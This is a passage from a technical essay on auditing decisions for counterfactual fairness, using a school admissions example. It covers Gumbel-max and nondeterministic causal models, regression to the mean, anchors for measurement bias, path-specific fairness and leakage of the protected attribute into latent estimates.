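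This relies on monotonicity, a condition that *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) describes as plausible but untestable. Here it means that nobody who took the course with A = 1 would have missed it with A = 0. This is reasonable if A = 1 only makes the course harder to take, but not if some people with A = 1 took it through a scheme reserved for their group. Without monotonicity, any probability from 0.4 to 1 is consistent with the data. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) addresses this kind of range.

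Plečko and Meinshausen use the same calculation, and point out that it cannot distinguish between people with the same record. To give each person a definite counterfactual value, they draw one at random. An auditor can report the probability instead. It also helps to keep the most detailed record available. If the school had stored only its decisions and not the scores, the auditor could say only that a rejected applicant with A = 1 would have had an 18 percent chance of being admitted with A = 0. With the score of 72, the auditor can say that the applicant would certainly have been admitted.

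With more than two categories, an analyst could divide the range from 0 to 1 into one interval per category and see which interval contains U. Oberst and Sontag show that the answer then depends on the order of the intervals, which is arbitrary. In their example, an intervention changes the probabilities of four categories as follows:

| | Category 1 | Category 2 | Category 3 | Category 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
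| Actual | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Counterfactual | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

If the intervals are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, a person in category 2 must have a U between 0.25 and 0.5. Under the counterfactual probabilities, that range belongs to category 3, so the person moves there. If the order is 1, 2, 4, 3, the range belongs to category 4, and the person moves to category 4 instead. The move to category 3 is especially odd, because category 3 has become less likely while category 2 is as likely as before.

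The Gumbel-max model avoids this by giving each category its own noise term:

1. For each category j, draw a number u_j between 0 and 1 and compute g_j = −log(−log u_j). This is called Gumbel noise.
2. Add g_j to the logarithm of the category's probability. The person belongs to the category with the highest total.
3. For the counterfactual, keep every g_j, put in the changed probabilities and see which category now has the highest total.

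The first two steps reproduce the original probabilities exactly. Since a person's category does not determine their noise terms, the auditor draws many sets of noise terms, keeps those that produce the person's actual category, and applies the third step to each.

Oberst and Sontag prove that under this model a person can move to another category only if that category's probability has been multiplied by a larger factor than the probability of their current one. In the example, the factor is 1 for category 2, 0.83 for category 3 and 2.5 for category 4, so a person in category 2 can move only to category 4. The model gives them a 23 percent chance of moving and a 77 percent chance of staying. With two categories, it gives the same probability as the threshold model, 0.4.

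Other models fit the same data. For categories with no natural order, Plečko and Meinshausen move as few people as possible between categories, so everyone in category 2 stays there. Oberst and Sontag use their model just to pick out cases for experts to review. In a simulation of hospital patients with sepsis, it predicted that some who had died would have gone home quickly under a new treatment policy. A review of one such case showed that the policy stopped treatment while the patient's blood sugar was dangerously low, because the model did not include blood sugar. An auditor could likewise use Gumbel-max counterfactuals to choose which applicants' files to read, without treating the counterfactuals as proof of unfairness.

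### Errors that diagnostics reveal, and errors they miss

All of these models need noise that is independent of A, so the auditor can check whether the residuals have the same distribution in every group. Comparing average residuals is not enough, because subtracting each group's own average makes the average residual zero in every group.

With two protected attributes, average residuals can reveal errors in the model. The Level 3 law school model of Kusner and colleagues adds an effect of race to an effect of sex. If Black women's test scores differ on average from what the two effects predict, their average residual will not be zero. The auditor should therefore check the average residual for every combination of attributes, then compare whole distributions by plotting the percentiles of one group's residuals against those of another.

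Biased sampling can also make residuals misleading. In a dataset of 48,842 people, often used for predicting income, Plečko and Meinshausen found that sex was related to age and race. They attributed this to biased sampling and dropped some records to reduce it. Without such a correction, part of a difference between men and women might be due to age. Subtracting group averages would hide the problem, so the auditor should also compare the groups on characteristics that A cannot have affected.

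A difference in spread is easier to find. In the example with standard deviations of 10 and 5, one group's residuals would be visibly more spread out than the other's. A location-scale model or a rank method corrects this. However, if an auditor uses a rank method on continuous features, matching distributions are not evidence for the model, because ranks are always spread evenly between 0 and 1 within each group.

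The most serious error leaves no trace in the scores. A single error term ties together everything unobserved about a person, so that anyone with the same residual must have the same counterfactual score. Suppose that applicants with A = 0 sit a better-run test, where knowledge counts for more and luck for less:

- X = 70 + 7K + e if A = 0
- X = 66 + 5K + 5e if A = 1

Both groups' scores have the same distributions as before, because 7² + 1² = 5² + 5². This is a rotation of the kind Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman describe. But the applicant's counterfactual score now depends on how many of their six points came from K and how many from e. With K = 1.2 and e = 0, they would have scored 78.4 and been admitted, but with K = 0 and e = 1.2, they would have scored 71.2 and been rejected.

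To get a probability, the auditor can use the algorithm in *Simulating counterfactuals* (Karvanen, Tikka and Vihola, 2023). It draws values for some background variables, solves for the others so that the results match the evidence, and resamples these solutions according to their probability. Here the auditor would draw many values of K, set e = 1.2 − K for each, and give more weight to the likelier values of e. The applicant reaches 74 with a probability of about 57 percent. The algorithm requires the full equations, though. An auditor who assumed a single error term would have reported 76 with certainty, and the residual plots would have looked perfect.

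Repeat sittings could reveal this error, because the correlation between two sittings would be 0.98 in the group with A = 0 and 0.5 in the group with A = 1. But no diagnostic can show whether the applicant would have had the same luck under the other value of A, since nobody sits the test under both.

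## Computing counterfactuals when features stay partly random

An auditor may decide that the applicant should keep their knowledge when A changes, but not their luck. In that case the six points by which the applicant beat their group's average no longer carry over whole. The auditor has to estimate how many of them came from knowledge, and the three steps become:

1. Abduction: infer a probability distribution for K from the applicant's score and A.
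2. Action: set A to 0.
3. Prediction: draw a value of K from that distribution, then draw a score from the distribution of scores for people with that K and A = 0. Apply the school's rule to the score, and repeat many times to get the chance of admission.

For the applicant, the auditor can use arithmetic instead of repeated draws. Before seeing the score, the auditor assumes that knowledge, K, has mean 0 and variance 1. The score of 72 implies that K + e = 1.2, where e is luck. Knowledge and luck have equal variance, so each accounts on average for half of that sum, and K now has mean 0.6. Its variance falls to 0.5, because the score gives some information about K but doesn't determine it.

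With A = 0 and new luck e′, the score is 70 + 5K + 5e′. It follows a normal distribution with mean 70 + 3 + 0 = 73 and variance 25 × 0.5 + 25 × 1 = 37.5, so its standard deviation is about 6.1 and the chance of reaching 74 is about 44 percent. When the noise was replayed, the score was exactly 76.

For larger models, such as the law school model with its three marks, there may be no short formula for the probability of the latent variables given a person's record. Kusner and colleagues then use Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws many values of these variables in proportion to that probability.

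### Why the score moves toward the average

The counterfactual score is three points lower than with replayed noise because the auditor attributes half of the applicant's good result to luck. This is regression to the mean. People who do well on one test have usually had some good luck, so they tend to do less well on the next. The same effect raises low scores. An applicant with A = 1 who scored 60, six points below the group's average, would have a counterfactual score of 64 with replayed noise but an average of 67 with newly drawn noise.

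The size of the shift depends on s, the share of the variation in scores that carries over. In the example, knowledge accounts for 25 of the 50 units of variance within each group, so s = 0.5. For any s, the applicant's counterfactual score has mean 70 + 6s and variance 50(1 − s²). If knowledge accounted for 80 percent of the variance, the mean would be 74.8 and the chance of admission about 57 percent. If it accounted for 20 percent, the figures would be 71.2 and 34 percent.

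The auditor could ignore s when the noise was replayed, but now needs to know it. The auditor can't estimate s from one score per applicant, because the scores have the same spread whatever s is. With repeat sittings, the auditor can estimate s as the correlation between them, if luck is fresh each time.

The auditor also has to decide what belongs in s. Suppose that half of the variance of e comes from nerves, and that the applicant is nervous at every test. If the auditor treats nerves as a second latent variable instead of as noise, s rises to 0.75. The mean becomes 74.5, and admission becomes more likely than not, with a chance of about 54 percent.

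Of the variance of 37.5, 12.5 comes from the auditor's uncertainty about K and 25 comes from new luck. More evidence reduces only the first part. If the applicant had sat the test twice and averaged 72, K would have mean 0.8 and variance 1/3, and the chance of admission with A = 0 would be 50 percent. If they had averaged 72 over a very large number of sittings, the auditor would know that K = 1.2, but a new score would still have a standard deviation of five points around 76 and a 34 percent chance of falling below 74. Some uncertainty would therefore remain even if the auditor knew everything about the applicant, unlike in the threshold model of the advanced course, where the probability reflected only the auditor's ignorance.

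The procedure so far covers only the world in which A changes. It does not specify whether the auditor should compare the new scores with the applicant's actual score of 72 or with a fresh set of scores with A = 1.

### Noise resampled in the counterfactual only

Epidemiologists have discussed random counterfactual outcomes since the 1980s, according to a short review in *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom* (2026). Beckers developed the fullest version, in which a variable's causes set its probability distribution and the actual result stays as it was.

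Beckers introduces the idea with a patient who goes untreated and dies. The condition kills all untreated patients and some treated ones. A deterministic model has to include a hidden fact that settles whether treatment would have saved this patient, but Beckers's model need not. If 60 percent of treated patients recover, this patient would have had a 60 percent chance of recovering with treatment.

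To preserve what actually happened, Beckers edits the model before changing anything, in a step called the actualized refinement:

1. For each variable, find the values that its causes actually had. For that combination of causes only, replace the probability distribution with the value that actually occurred.
2. Set A to its hypothetical value, and draw the other variables in causal order from the edited model.

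For the applicant's actual values, A = 1 and their own K, the edited model gives a score of 72 with certainty, so setting A to 1 gives 72 again. The distributions for A = 0 are unchanged, so setting A to 0 gives the distribution around 73.

The second result is an instance of consistency, the principle that an intervention that changes nothing leaves the actual result the same. Researchers in causal inference generally treat this principle as fundamental, but a model with random features can easily violate it. Beckers discusses a similar logic by Fausto Barbero. In that logic, when Alice flips a coin and it lands heads, it is not true that the coin would have landed heads if Alice had flipped it. Barbero takes the statement to be about flipping the coin again. Beckers objects that this makes it a prediction about a future flip, not a counterfactual about the present one.

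The refinement also matters for random events further down the causal chain. Suppose a panel admits half of the applicants who score at least 70 but less than 74, considering only that they are in that band, and it has rejected the applicant. If A had been 0, the applicant's score would have had a 25 percent chance of falling in the same band. In those cases the panel's decision has the same cause as before, so the refinement keeps the rejection, and the chance of admission remains 44 percent. An auditor who redrew the panel's decision as well would get about 56 percent.

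Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, proves that for a single hypothetical change this procedure gives the same answers as a deterministic model with an independent noise term for each combination of causes. For the test score, this is Dawid's version with noise e₀ when A = 0, noise e₁ when A = 1, and zero correlation between them. By writing the two noise terms separately, an auditor can therefore use ordinary software for deterministic models. Beckers also shows that a method by Galhotra and Halpern is equivalent, and finds the same independence assumption in earlier work by several statisticians, including a brief suggestion by Dawid.

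A single additive noise term would defeat the purpose, because everyone would keep their rank. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) shows that carelessly altering the equation to change the counterfactuals can also change what the model implies about data and experiments.

### When independent luck is a reasonable assumption

Independence means that the applicant's actual luck gives no information about the luck they would have had with A = 0. Beckers defends independence only for causally complete models, where no omitted cause gives further information about a feature once the model's variables are given, so any remaining variation is due to chance.

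The advanced course example shows what can go wrong when a model is incomplete. If the model has no latent variable, a person who took the course despite the disadvantage of A = 1 would have had only a 70 percent chance of taking it with A = 0, the same as anyone else. That is hard to believe, because a person who takes a demanding course is probably able or motivated, and would have been so with A = 0 too. The model gives this result because it treats ability and motivation as chance.

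Data can sometimes show that a model is incomplete. In Mueller and Pearl's invented drug example, men who chose for themselves survived more often than men in either arm of the trial, which could not happen if survival depended only on the drug and chance. Something hidden must therefore have influenced both their choices and survival. A model without it would multiply the 49 percent who survive with the drug by the 79 percent who die without it, and estimate that the drug saves about 39 percent of the men, when the correct figure is 49 percent.

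Beckers requires variables with a shared cause to be independent once that cause is in the model, and notes that this can fail when the model describes the cause too coarsely. In a well-known example, a cue ball strikes two other balls, each of which may go into a pocket. If the model records only that a collision happened, learning that one ball went in changes the probability that the other did. Recording the cue ball's exact momentum removes this dependence. Similarly, if applicants take two exams on the same day, illness can lower both marks. An auditor who redraws the two marks separately would produce too many applicants who did well on one exam and badly on the other. The model needs a variable for the applicant's health that day, which the auditor can keep or redraw once for both exams.

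Completeness is easiest to defend for systems that people have built. In *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2025) considers language models that draw each piece of text at random from a distribution they compute. Suppose a school uses one to grade essays, and an auditor wants to know what grade an essay would have received with a different name at the top. Beckers proves that the auditor can run the model on the changed essay, because when the model is treated as nondeterministic, the original grade gives no information about the counterfactual one. The auditor does not need access to the model's internal workings.

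Other researchers have proposed holding the sampling noise fixed instead, using the Gumbel-max method, which tends to keep the new output close to the old one. Beckers accepts that this is useful for purposes such as comparing several language models with fewer samples. But it is a disadvantage when explaining an output, because the aim there is to find small changes to the input that change the output a lot. Beckers concludes that deterministic and non-deterministic counterfactuals suit different contexts. An applicant's performance on a test is a harder case, because nobody has a full list of its causes.

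Researchers have begun to extend Beckers's models. *Robust Counterfactual Policy Optimisation via Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) applies them to Markov decision processes, which describe a series of decisions whose results are partly random. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) derives bounds on the probability that one event caused another when the mechanisms are irreducibly random. Allowing for chance can therefore produce a range instead of a single figure like the applicant's 44 percent, which is exact only because the example specifies the distributions of knowledge and luck.

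An auditor should report the probability of a different decision, not just its possibility. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) defines an outcome as counterfactually dependent on a cause if changing the cause might have changed the outcome. This definition is too easy to satisfy when scores follow a normal distribution, which gives every range of scores some probability, though it is sensible for the patient. An applicant with A = 1 who scored 50 would have had a 2.5 percent chance of reaching 74 with A = 0. By this definition, that applicant's rejection depends on A just as much as the rejection of the applicant who scored 72.

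### Noise resampled in both worlds

When the auditor redraws luck only where A has changed, the average score rises only from 72 to 73, because removing the penalty adds four points but losing the applicant's good luck takes away three on average. To measure the effect of A alone, the auditor can redraw luck in both worlds.

*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* makes the features a function of the latent variable, the sensitive attribute and noise. It computes every counterfactual with an independent copy of the noise, even when the attribute keeps its actual value. The applicant's score with A = 1 is therefore also uncertain, with a mean of 66 + 3 = 69 and a variance of 37.5. The chance of admission is about 21 percent with A = 1 and 44 percent with A = 0. The two score distributions differ only in their means, by the four-point penalty.

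That paper's calculation is simpler because it assumes the latent variable is recoverable. Abduction then yields a single value, and the scores vary only because of the new noise. If the auditor knew that the applicant's K was 0.6, the averages would still be 69 and 73, but the standard deviation would be five points and the chances of admission about 16 and 42 percent. With only one test score, the auditor has to average over all the values K might have.

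Redrawing the noise in both worlds breaks consistency for the individual. The applicant scored 72, but setting A to 1, the value it already has, almost always produces a different score. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* accepts this deliberately, on the grounds that redrawing "averages out idiosyncratic shocks". A test of the predictor should not depend on chance events, such as whether a student's neighbour was noisy that week.

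The auditor also needs no assumption about how a person's luck with A = 1 (e₁) relates to the luck they would have had with A = 0 (e₀). The calculation uses only the distribution of scores for each combination of K and A, so it does not depend on the correlation between e₀ and e₁, which no experiment can reveal. The auditor still has to know how much of the score reflects knowledge.

Consistency still holds in distribution. If the auditor redraws the scores of everyone with A = 1, the new scores have the same average (66) and standard deviation (7.1) as the actual ones, and the school would again admit about 13 percent of the group. But only about 36 percent of those the school actually admitted would get in again.

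This is a serious drawback if the audit is meant to answer the applicant's complaint. Beckers's objection about the coin applies here too. A 21 percent chance of admission with A = 1 is a reasonable forecast for an applicant with this record who sits the test again, but it does not describe the rejected application, because a score of 72 cannot meet a threshold of 74. An auditor who redraws the noise in both worlds uses the applicant's features only as evidence about K.

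The same drawback matters much less to a school reviewing its admission rule. The school wants to know how the rule treats people with a given level of knowledge, and one person's good or bad day obscures that. It can also act on the result, because future applicants will have new luck. An auditor who uses these figures should present them as chances for applicants with a certain record, and not tell the applicant that they had a 21 percent chance of getting in with a score of 72.

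In the example of the language model that grades essays, an auditor who resamples only in the counterfactual keeps the grade that the essay received and runs the model repeatedly with the new name. An auditor who resamples in both worlds also runs it repeatedly with the original name. If the original grade was unusually low, the first method could show an improvement unrelated to the name. Resampling in both worlds would expose this, but it would not undo the low grade that the student received.

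### When the auditor redraws knowledge as well

The auditor could go further and redraw K from its population distribution. The share s that carries over is then zero, and the applicant's score with A = 0 has mean 70 and variance 50, like everyone else's. Replaying the noise is the opposite extreme, with s = 1, a mean of 76 and zero variance.

| What the auditor does | Score with A = 1 | Score with A = 0 | Chance of admission with A = 1 | Chance of admission with A = 0 |
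|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps knowledge and luck | 72 | 76 | 0% | 100% |
| Keeps knowledge, redraws luck only where A changes | 72 | Mean 73, variance 37.5 | 0% | 44% |
| Keeps knowledge, redraws luck in both worlds | Mean 69, variance 37.5 | Mean 73, variance 37.5 | 21% | 44% |
| Redraws knowledge and luck in both worlds | Mean 66, variance 50 | Mean 70, variance 50 | 13% | 29% |

The last row doesn't use the applicant's record, so someone who scored 40 would get the same figures as someone who scored 72. The auditor has skipped abduction and forecast what would happen to applicants in general if an intervention set everyone's A to 1 or to 0. Because nothing in the model influences A, these forecasts equal the admission rates the school already sees in the two groups.

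Kusner and colleagues considered a fairness criterion based on such forecasts, which would require predictions to have the same distribution whatever value an intervention gives A. They rejected it because effects on individuals can cancel out, as in the coin example of Loftus and colleagues. They argue that ruling out such cancelling in a particular case means making a claim about what would have happened to individuals, which needs the kind of counterfactual assumptions the criterion was meant to avoid.

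## When the protected attribute affects the latent variable itself

So far A has had no effect on the applicant's knowledge. But if people with A = 1 tend to go to worse schools, they may know less than they would have known with A = 0. The auditor can allow for this by giving knowledge its own equation:

K = −0.6A + h

Here h is a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It represents everything else that shapes knowledge, such as aptitude and effort. The background variable is now h instead of K, so h keeps its value when A changes. K is still latent, but changing A from 1 to 0 raises it by 0.6. Lemma 1 therefore applies to a predictor that uses only h, but not to one that uses only K, even if the auditor could work out K exactly.

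Putting the new equation into the old one gives

X = 70 + 5(−0.6A + h) − 4A + 5e = 70 − 7A + 5h + 5e

Having A = 1 now lowers an applicant's score by seven points, four directly and three through knowledge. The average in that group falls from 66 to 63, and the school admits about 6 percent of them instead of 13 percent. The applicant who scored 72 is nine points above the new average, so h + e = 1.8. Their K + e is still 1.2, because the direct penalty has not changed.

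### Three answers for one applicant

The counterfactual score depends on what the auditor carries over when setting A to 0:

| What stays the same | Score with A = 0 | Question |
|---|---|---|
| K and e | 70 + 5 × 1.2 = 76 | What would the applicant have scored with the knowledge they have now, but without the direct penalty? |
| h and e | 70 + 5 × 1.8 = 79 | What would the applicant have scored if A had been 0 all along, including during their schooling? |
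| Neither knowledge nor luck | Mean 70, variance 50 | How would applicants in general score with A = 0? |

Holding K fixed blocks the path from A through K to the score. Under the equation for K, knowledge rises by 0.6 when A changes to 0. An auditor who keeps the old value overrides that equation, which amounts to deleting the arrow from A to K. Only the direct effect remains, so the score rises by four points instead of seven. If the auditor redraws luck, the score averages 71.5 with K held fixed and 74.5 with h held fixed, so the gap is still three points.

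Counterfactual fairness is defined with background variables held fixed, so the counterfactual score must be 79. An auditor who reports 76 has treated the effect of schooling as fair, perhaps without noticing. This applicant passes the threshold of 74 either way, but someone with A = 1 who scored 69 would have scored 73 with K held fixed and 76 with h held fixed. The choice of which variable to hold fixed changes the result for everyone with A = 1 who scored at least 67 but less than 70, about 12 percent of the group.

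### Two models that fit the same scores

The auditor knows that the seven points divide into four and three only because the example stipulates it. The school's records show just that one group averages 70 and the other 63. Another auditor might believe that A has no effect on knowledge and that the test itself takes off all seven points:

X = 70 + 5K − 7A + 5e

With K a standard normal variable in both groups, this model implies exactly the same scores as the schooling model, however many applicants the school records. It also gives the applicant a counterfactual score of 79. Yet the two models disagree about K:

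| | A affects schooling | A affects only the test |
|---|---|---|
| Average K in the group with A = 1 | −0.6 | 0 |
| The applicant's K + e | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Counterfactual score with K and e held fixed | 76 | 79 |
| Is K a fair input? | No, A affects it | Yes, by Lemma 1 |

K in the second model is the same quantity as h in the first, so two auditors could compute the same number for every applicant and disagree about whether it measures knowledge or knowledge relative to others with the same A. In the law school model of Kusner and colleagues, K has the same distribution for every race and sex. If race affected what students had learned, that effect would appear in the model as a direct effect of race on their marks, and K would be closer to h than to what a teacher would call knowledge.

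Other divisions fit just as well. For example, if the test had no direct penalty and A lowered knowledge by 1.4, holding K fixed would leave the applicant's score at 72, and the rejection would stand.

### Why more tests help only with an anchor

Psychometricians, who study how to measure mental traits, have long dealt with this problem. They require measurement invariance, which means that people with the same level of a trait have the same distribution of responses regardless of their group. A question that violates this has differential item functioning. *Differential Item Functioning* (Wallin and Huang, 2026) reviews ways to separate this bias from a real group difference in the trait.

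Suppose the school adds a second test, which knowledge and luck affect in the same way as the first, and the group with A = 1 averages three points lower on it. If the second test has no direct penalty, the three points must come from knowledge. K then differs by 0.6 between the groups, and the first test has a direct penalty of four points. If instead the first test has no direct penalty, K differs by 1.4 and the second test favours applicants with A = 1 by four points. The scores show only that the first test is four points harder on that group than the second.

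A test or question that the analyst assumes to be free of group bias is called an anchor. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items*, show why a model needs one. In the notation used here, they write the log odds of a correct answer to question j as

aⱼK + dⱼ + γⱼA

where aⱼ is how strongly the answer depends on knowledge, dⱼ is how easy the question is, and γⱼ is its direct group bias. Adding any number c to the average knowledge of the group with A = 1, and subtracting aⱼc from each γⱼ, leaves every probability unchanged. With at least three questions and very large groups, this is the only ambiguity left in their model. A single question known to have γⱼ = 0 removes it. Without such a question, a hundred biased ones would leave it in place, though they would help to separate knowledge from luck.

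Anchoring on a biased question shifts its bias onto the other questions and the latent trait. Wallin and Huang give an example with five questions whose direct effects in favour of one group are 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8. If the analyst takes the fifth as the anchor, the estimated effects become −0.8, −0.8, −0.8, −0.2 and 0, and the group's estimated average trait rises by 0.8. The three unbiased questions now appear to disadvantage the group, although the model fits exactly as well as before.

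When nobody knows which questions are unbiased, an analyst can assume that most of them are. Chen and colleagues choose the version of the model with the smallest sum of absolute direct effects. If all the questions depend equally on the trait, this method finds the true version whenever more than half are unbiased. It would work in the five-question example. However, if bias lowered every test score by four points for applicants with A = 1, the method would find no bias and attribute the whole gap to knowledge. This could easily happen if all the tests were in a language that one group spoke less well. Wallin and Huang point out that the responses alone do not justify the assumption that bias is rare or the alternative assumption that biases average out to zero.

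An anchor must also have the same expected score in both groups at a given level of the latent variable. *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* (2026) uses four anchor questions to compare Black and White survey respondents. It finds that answers generally depend on the trait to a similar degree in both groups, and argues that this is enough to compare the groups' average traits, even if the questions' thresholds differ. That condition seems too weak. In both of the school's rival models, an extra unit of knowledge adds five points in each group, but the models still lead to different conclusions about average knowledge.

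An anchor therefore has to be justified by its content. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (Suk and Lyu, 2026) discusses a New York algebra question that required students to know how many wheels a bicycle and a tricycle have. That question would be a poor anchor for comparing native speakers with students still learning English. The paper also discusses an SAT question about basketball, which about 27 percent more boys than girls answered correctly. That comparison does not adjust for mathematical ability, so it does not prove bias, but the basketball setting is a good reason not to use the question as an anchor.

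### Deciding which effects are unfair

Suppose an anchor shows that A lowers applicants' scores by four points directly and by three through its effect on knowledge. The auditor still has to decide whether the three points are unfair. Under path-specific fairness, the auditor makes that decision explicit by listing the causal paths along which A should have no influence.

Kusner and colleagues included a version of this idea in the appendix to their 2017 paper, and Chiappa and Gillam developed it into a method in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018). Their motivating case was graduate admissions at Berkeley, where 45.5 percent of male applicants and 30.4 percent of female applicants got in. Women had applied more often to departments with low admission rates, and Chiappa and Gillam did not consider the effect of that choice unfair. They call a decision fair if it would have been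 the same had A been different along the unfair paths only.

For a linear model, the method follows the usual three steps with replayed noise, except that the analyst sets A to a baseline value only where its influence is unfair. With A = 0 as the baseline, the applicant's score becomes 76 if only the direct effect is unfair, 75 if only the effect through knowledge is unfair, and 79 if both are.

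Variables further down the causal graph must be corrected too. If applicants with better knowledge get better references from their teachers, and the effect of schooling is unfair, the reference needs correcting even if the teacher treats both groups alike. Chiappa and Gillam correct such features instead of discarding or averaging over them, which keeps the rest of the information about the individual. More recent research, such as *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care* (2025), deals with effects that pass through one of several intermediate variables.

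*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* calls the score of 76 a nested counterfactual. It combines a test taken with A = 0 and knowledge acquired with A = 1, but no one has both values of A. Suk and Lyu avoid this difficulty by splitting a characteristic into parts that someone could change separately. For students learning English, one part is vocabulary, which affects whether they understand a question. Another is how well they follow lessons in English, which affects how much mathematics they learn. The score of 76 corresponds to changing only the first part, which a test designer could try by rewording the questions.

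Several authors would allow the path through knowledge. Suk (2026), in *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research*, treats ability as a legitimate reason for groups to differ in their answers, so only the direct path is unfair. *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) proposes a general rule that a path from group to decision is objectionable unless it passes through the fact that the decision is about. A school selecting for present knowledge would then use 76. But if the school wants to select for potential, present knowledge is only evidence of it, and the path through schooling is no longer exempt under the rule.

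The law allows for both views. Plečko and Bareinboim place two American legal doctrines at the ends of a range. Disparate treatment rules out a direct effect of the protected attribute, while disparate impact, in its extreme form, rules out any effect. Between these extremes, "business necessity" determines which indirect effects an organisation may keep. Plečko and Bareinboim add that society may be responsible for the effect through department choice even if the university is not.

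*Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) describes path-specific fairness as letting institutions decide which paths are admissible. A school could use that discretion to avoid answering for unequal schooling. An auditor should therefore report both 76 and 79, and state who judged the difference acceptable.

The two models that fit the same scores also have different legal implications, so a school could face a different legal argument depending on an assumption it cannot test with its scores. *The Neutrality Fallacy* (2024) argues that correcting a biased measurement is close to ordinary equal treatment, whereas correcting for real inequality serves a more ambitious, substantive kind of equality. If test bias lowers a score by seven points, adding them back corrects the measurement. If three of those points come from worse schooling instead, adding back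 all seven also compensates for a disadvantage that the test measured correctly.

A simple count of changed decisions does not show which path caused the changes, as *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms* (2026) notes. At Berkeley, an auditor who allows the path through department choice can compare men and women within each department. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) shows that, if no hidden variable confounds the comparison, the path-dependent criterion from the 2017 appendix amounts to testing whether admission is independent of sex among applicants to the same department. The school would have to make the comparison with an estimate of K, because knowledge, unlike department choice, is not recorded.

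### When A leaks into the estimate

Leakage occurs when an estimate of a latent variable depends on A but the true variable does not. Suppose A has no effect on knowledge, but the test lowers one group's scores by seven points. An auditor estimates knowledge from the score alone, as (X − 70)/10, which attributes half of any deviation from 70 to luck. The estimate averages −0.7 in that group and 0 in the other, although the two groups are equally knowledgeable.

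The same mistake can occur when a neural network infers the latent variables. *Disentangled Representation with Causal Constraints for Counterfactual Fairness* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each record into a few latent numbers from which it can approximately reconstruct the record. The paper treats these numbers as non-descendants of A, which would make any predictor based on them fair by Lemma 1. Its proof assumes that the network has learned perfectly. In practice, the network calculates the numbers from features that A affects, so an auditor has to check whether the numbers still carry information about A.

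Comparing the distribution of the estimates between groups is a good first check. Chiappa and Gillam generated data with a nonlinear effect of A and fitted a linear model that left it out. The missing effect ended up in the estimated noise, whose distribution then differed between the groups. The same happened with an explicit latent variable, even though the model assumed that variable was independent of A.

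Adding a penalty during training for differences between the groups' latent distributions reduced the leakage, but a latent variable can become independent of A by losing most of its useful information. In a model predicting income, the penalty cut the largest such difference by about 99 percent, while the accuracy of the fair predictions fell from 81.7 to 80.2 percent. With much longer training, accuracy dropped to 74.0 percent, no better than a dummy classifier.

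An appendix to *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* reports the effect of worsening the estimate of the latent variable V in a controlled way. The method equalises the groups' predictions among people with the same latent value. The experiments use simulated data, where the true V is known and independent of A. For scale, the uncorrected predictor has an unfairness of 0.33 on these data, and the corrected one has 0.0005.

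In one experiment, random noise independent of A was added to V, and unfairness rose but stayed below 0.05. In another, V was replaced with (1 − λ)V + λX, a mixture of the latent variable and the biased features. Unfairness grew in proportion to λ before levelling off, and the predictions moved back toward those of the uncorrected predictor. So a noisy estimate of V does much less harm than one that contains the group bias.

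Prediction error fell in both experiments as fairness got worse, so an auditor shouldn't take better accuracy as a sign that the latent variable is well estimated.

The researchers found a similar pattern in real data. They applied their method with latent variables from an ordinary autoencoder and from one with a penalty like Chiappa and Gillam's. In this table, 1 is the value for the uncorrected predictor:

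| Data | Autoencoder | Prediction error | Counterfactual unfairness | Departure from demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law students | Ordinary | 1.003 | 0.290 | 0.716 |
| Law students | Penalised | 1.027 | 0.014 | 0.010 |
| Communities and crime | Ordinary | 1.106 | 0.065 | 0.147 |
| Communities and crime | Penalised | 1.324 | 0.000 | 0.001 |

Leakage can also make the test miss unfairness, because the test compares people with the same estimated latent value. If the estimate mostly repeats the biased features, the test resembles comparing two applicants who both scored 72, which makes the school's rule look fair. With the ordinary autoencoder, even the uncorrected law school predictor had an unfairness of only 0.0005 before rescaling, and leakage is a likely reason.

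The penalty is appropriate only if the latent variable should be independent of A. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* assumes that it is, but in the schooling model K averages 0.6 lower when A = 1. Forcing the estimates to match would make them estimates of h instead of K. That suits an auditor who considers the effect of schooling unfair. But if the school may select on present knowledge, matching is unsuitable because it would overstate what applicants with A = 1 know compared with the others.

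*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically, and in experiments on five tabular datasets and two sets of chest X-rays, that removing demographic information can create new bias. Some of that information is necessary when group membership and the outcome are related. The auditor therefore needs an anchor to show how much of a group difference is real before removing it from an estimate of K. If the groups differ by three points on an unbiased second test, their estimates of K should differ by 0.6, and any difference beyond that is leakage.

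## What data cannot settle and how to report the range

Neither an anchor nor repeat sittings can show whether the applicant who scored 72 would have had the same luck with A = 0, but the auditor can still work out how much the finding depends on the answer. The simplest case is the original model, in which A lowers the score by four points and does not affect knowledge.

### Two potential scores, one observation

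Each applicant has two potential scores, X₀ with A = 0 and X₁ with A = 1, but the school records only one of them. A randomised experiment has the same limit. If A were the name on the test paper and a lottery assigned the names, the experimenter would see X₀ for some people and X₁ for the others. The experimenter could learn how each score is distributed, but not how the two are related within one person. Having people retake the test under the other name would not solve this, because luck could affect their second score differently.

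Silva turns this into an argument about fairness. With the numbers of the example, it goes as follows:

1. Suppose that X₀ and X₁ are jointly normal. Their means are 70 and 66, and both have a variance of 50. One more number is needed to describe the pair, the correlation s between the two scores.
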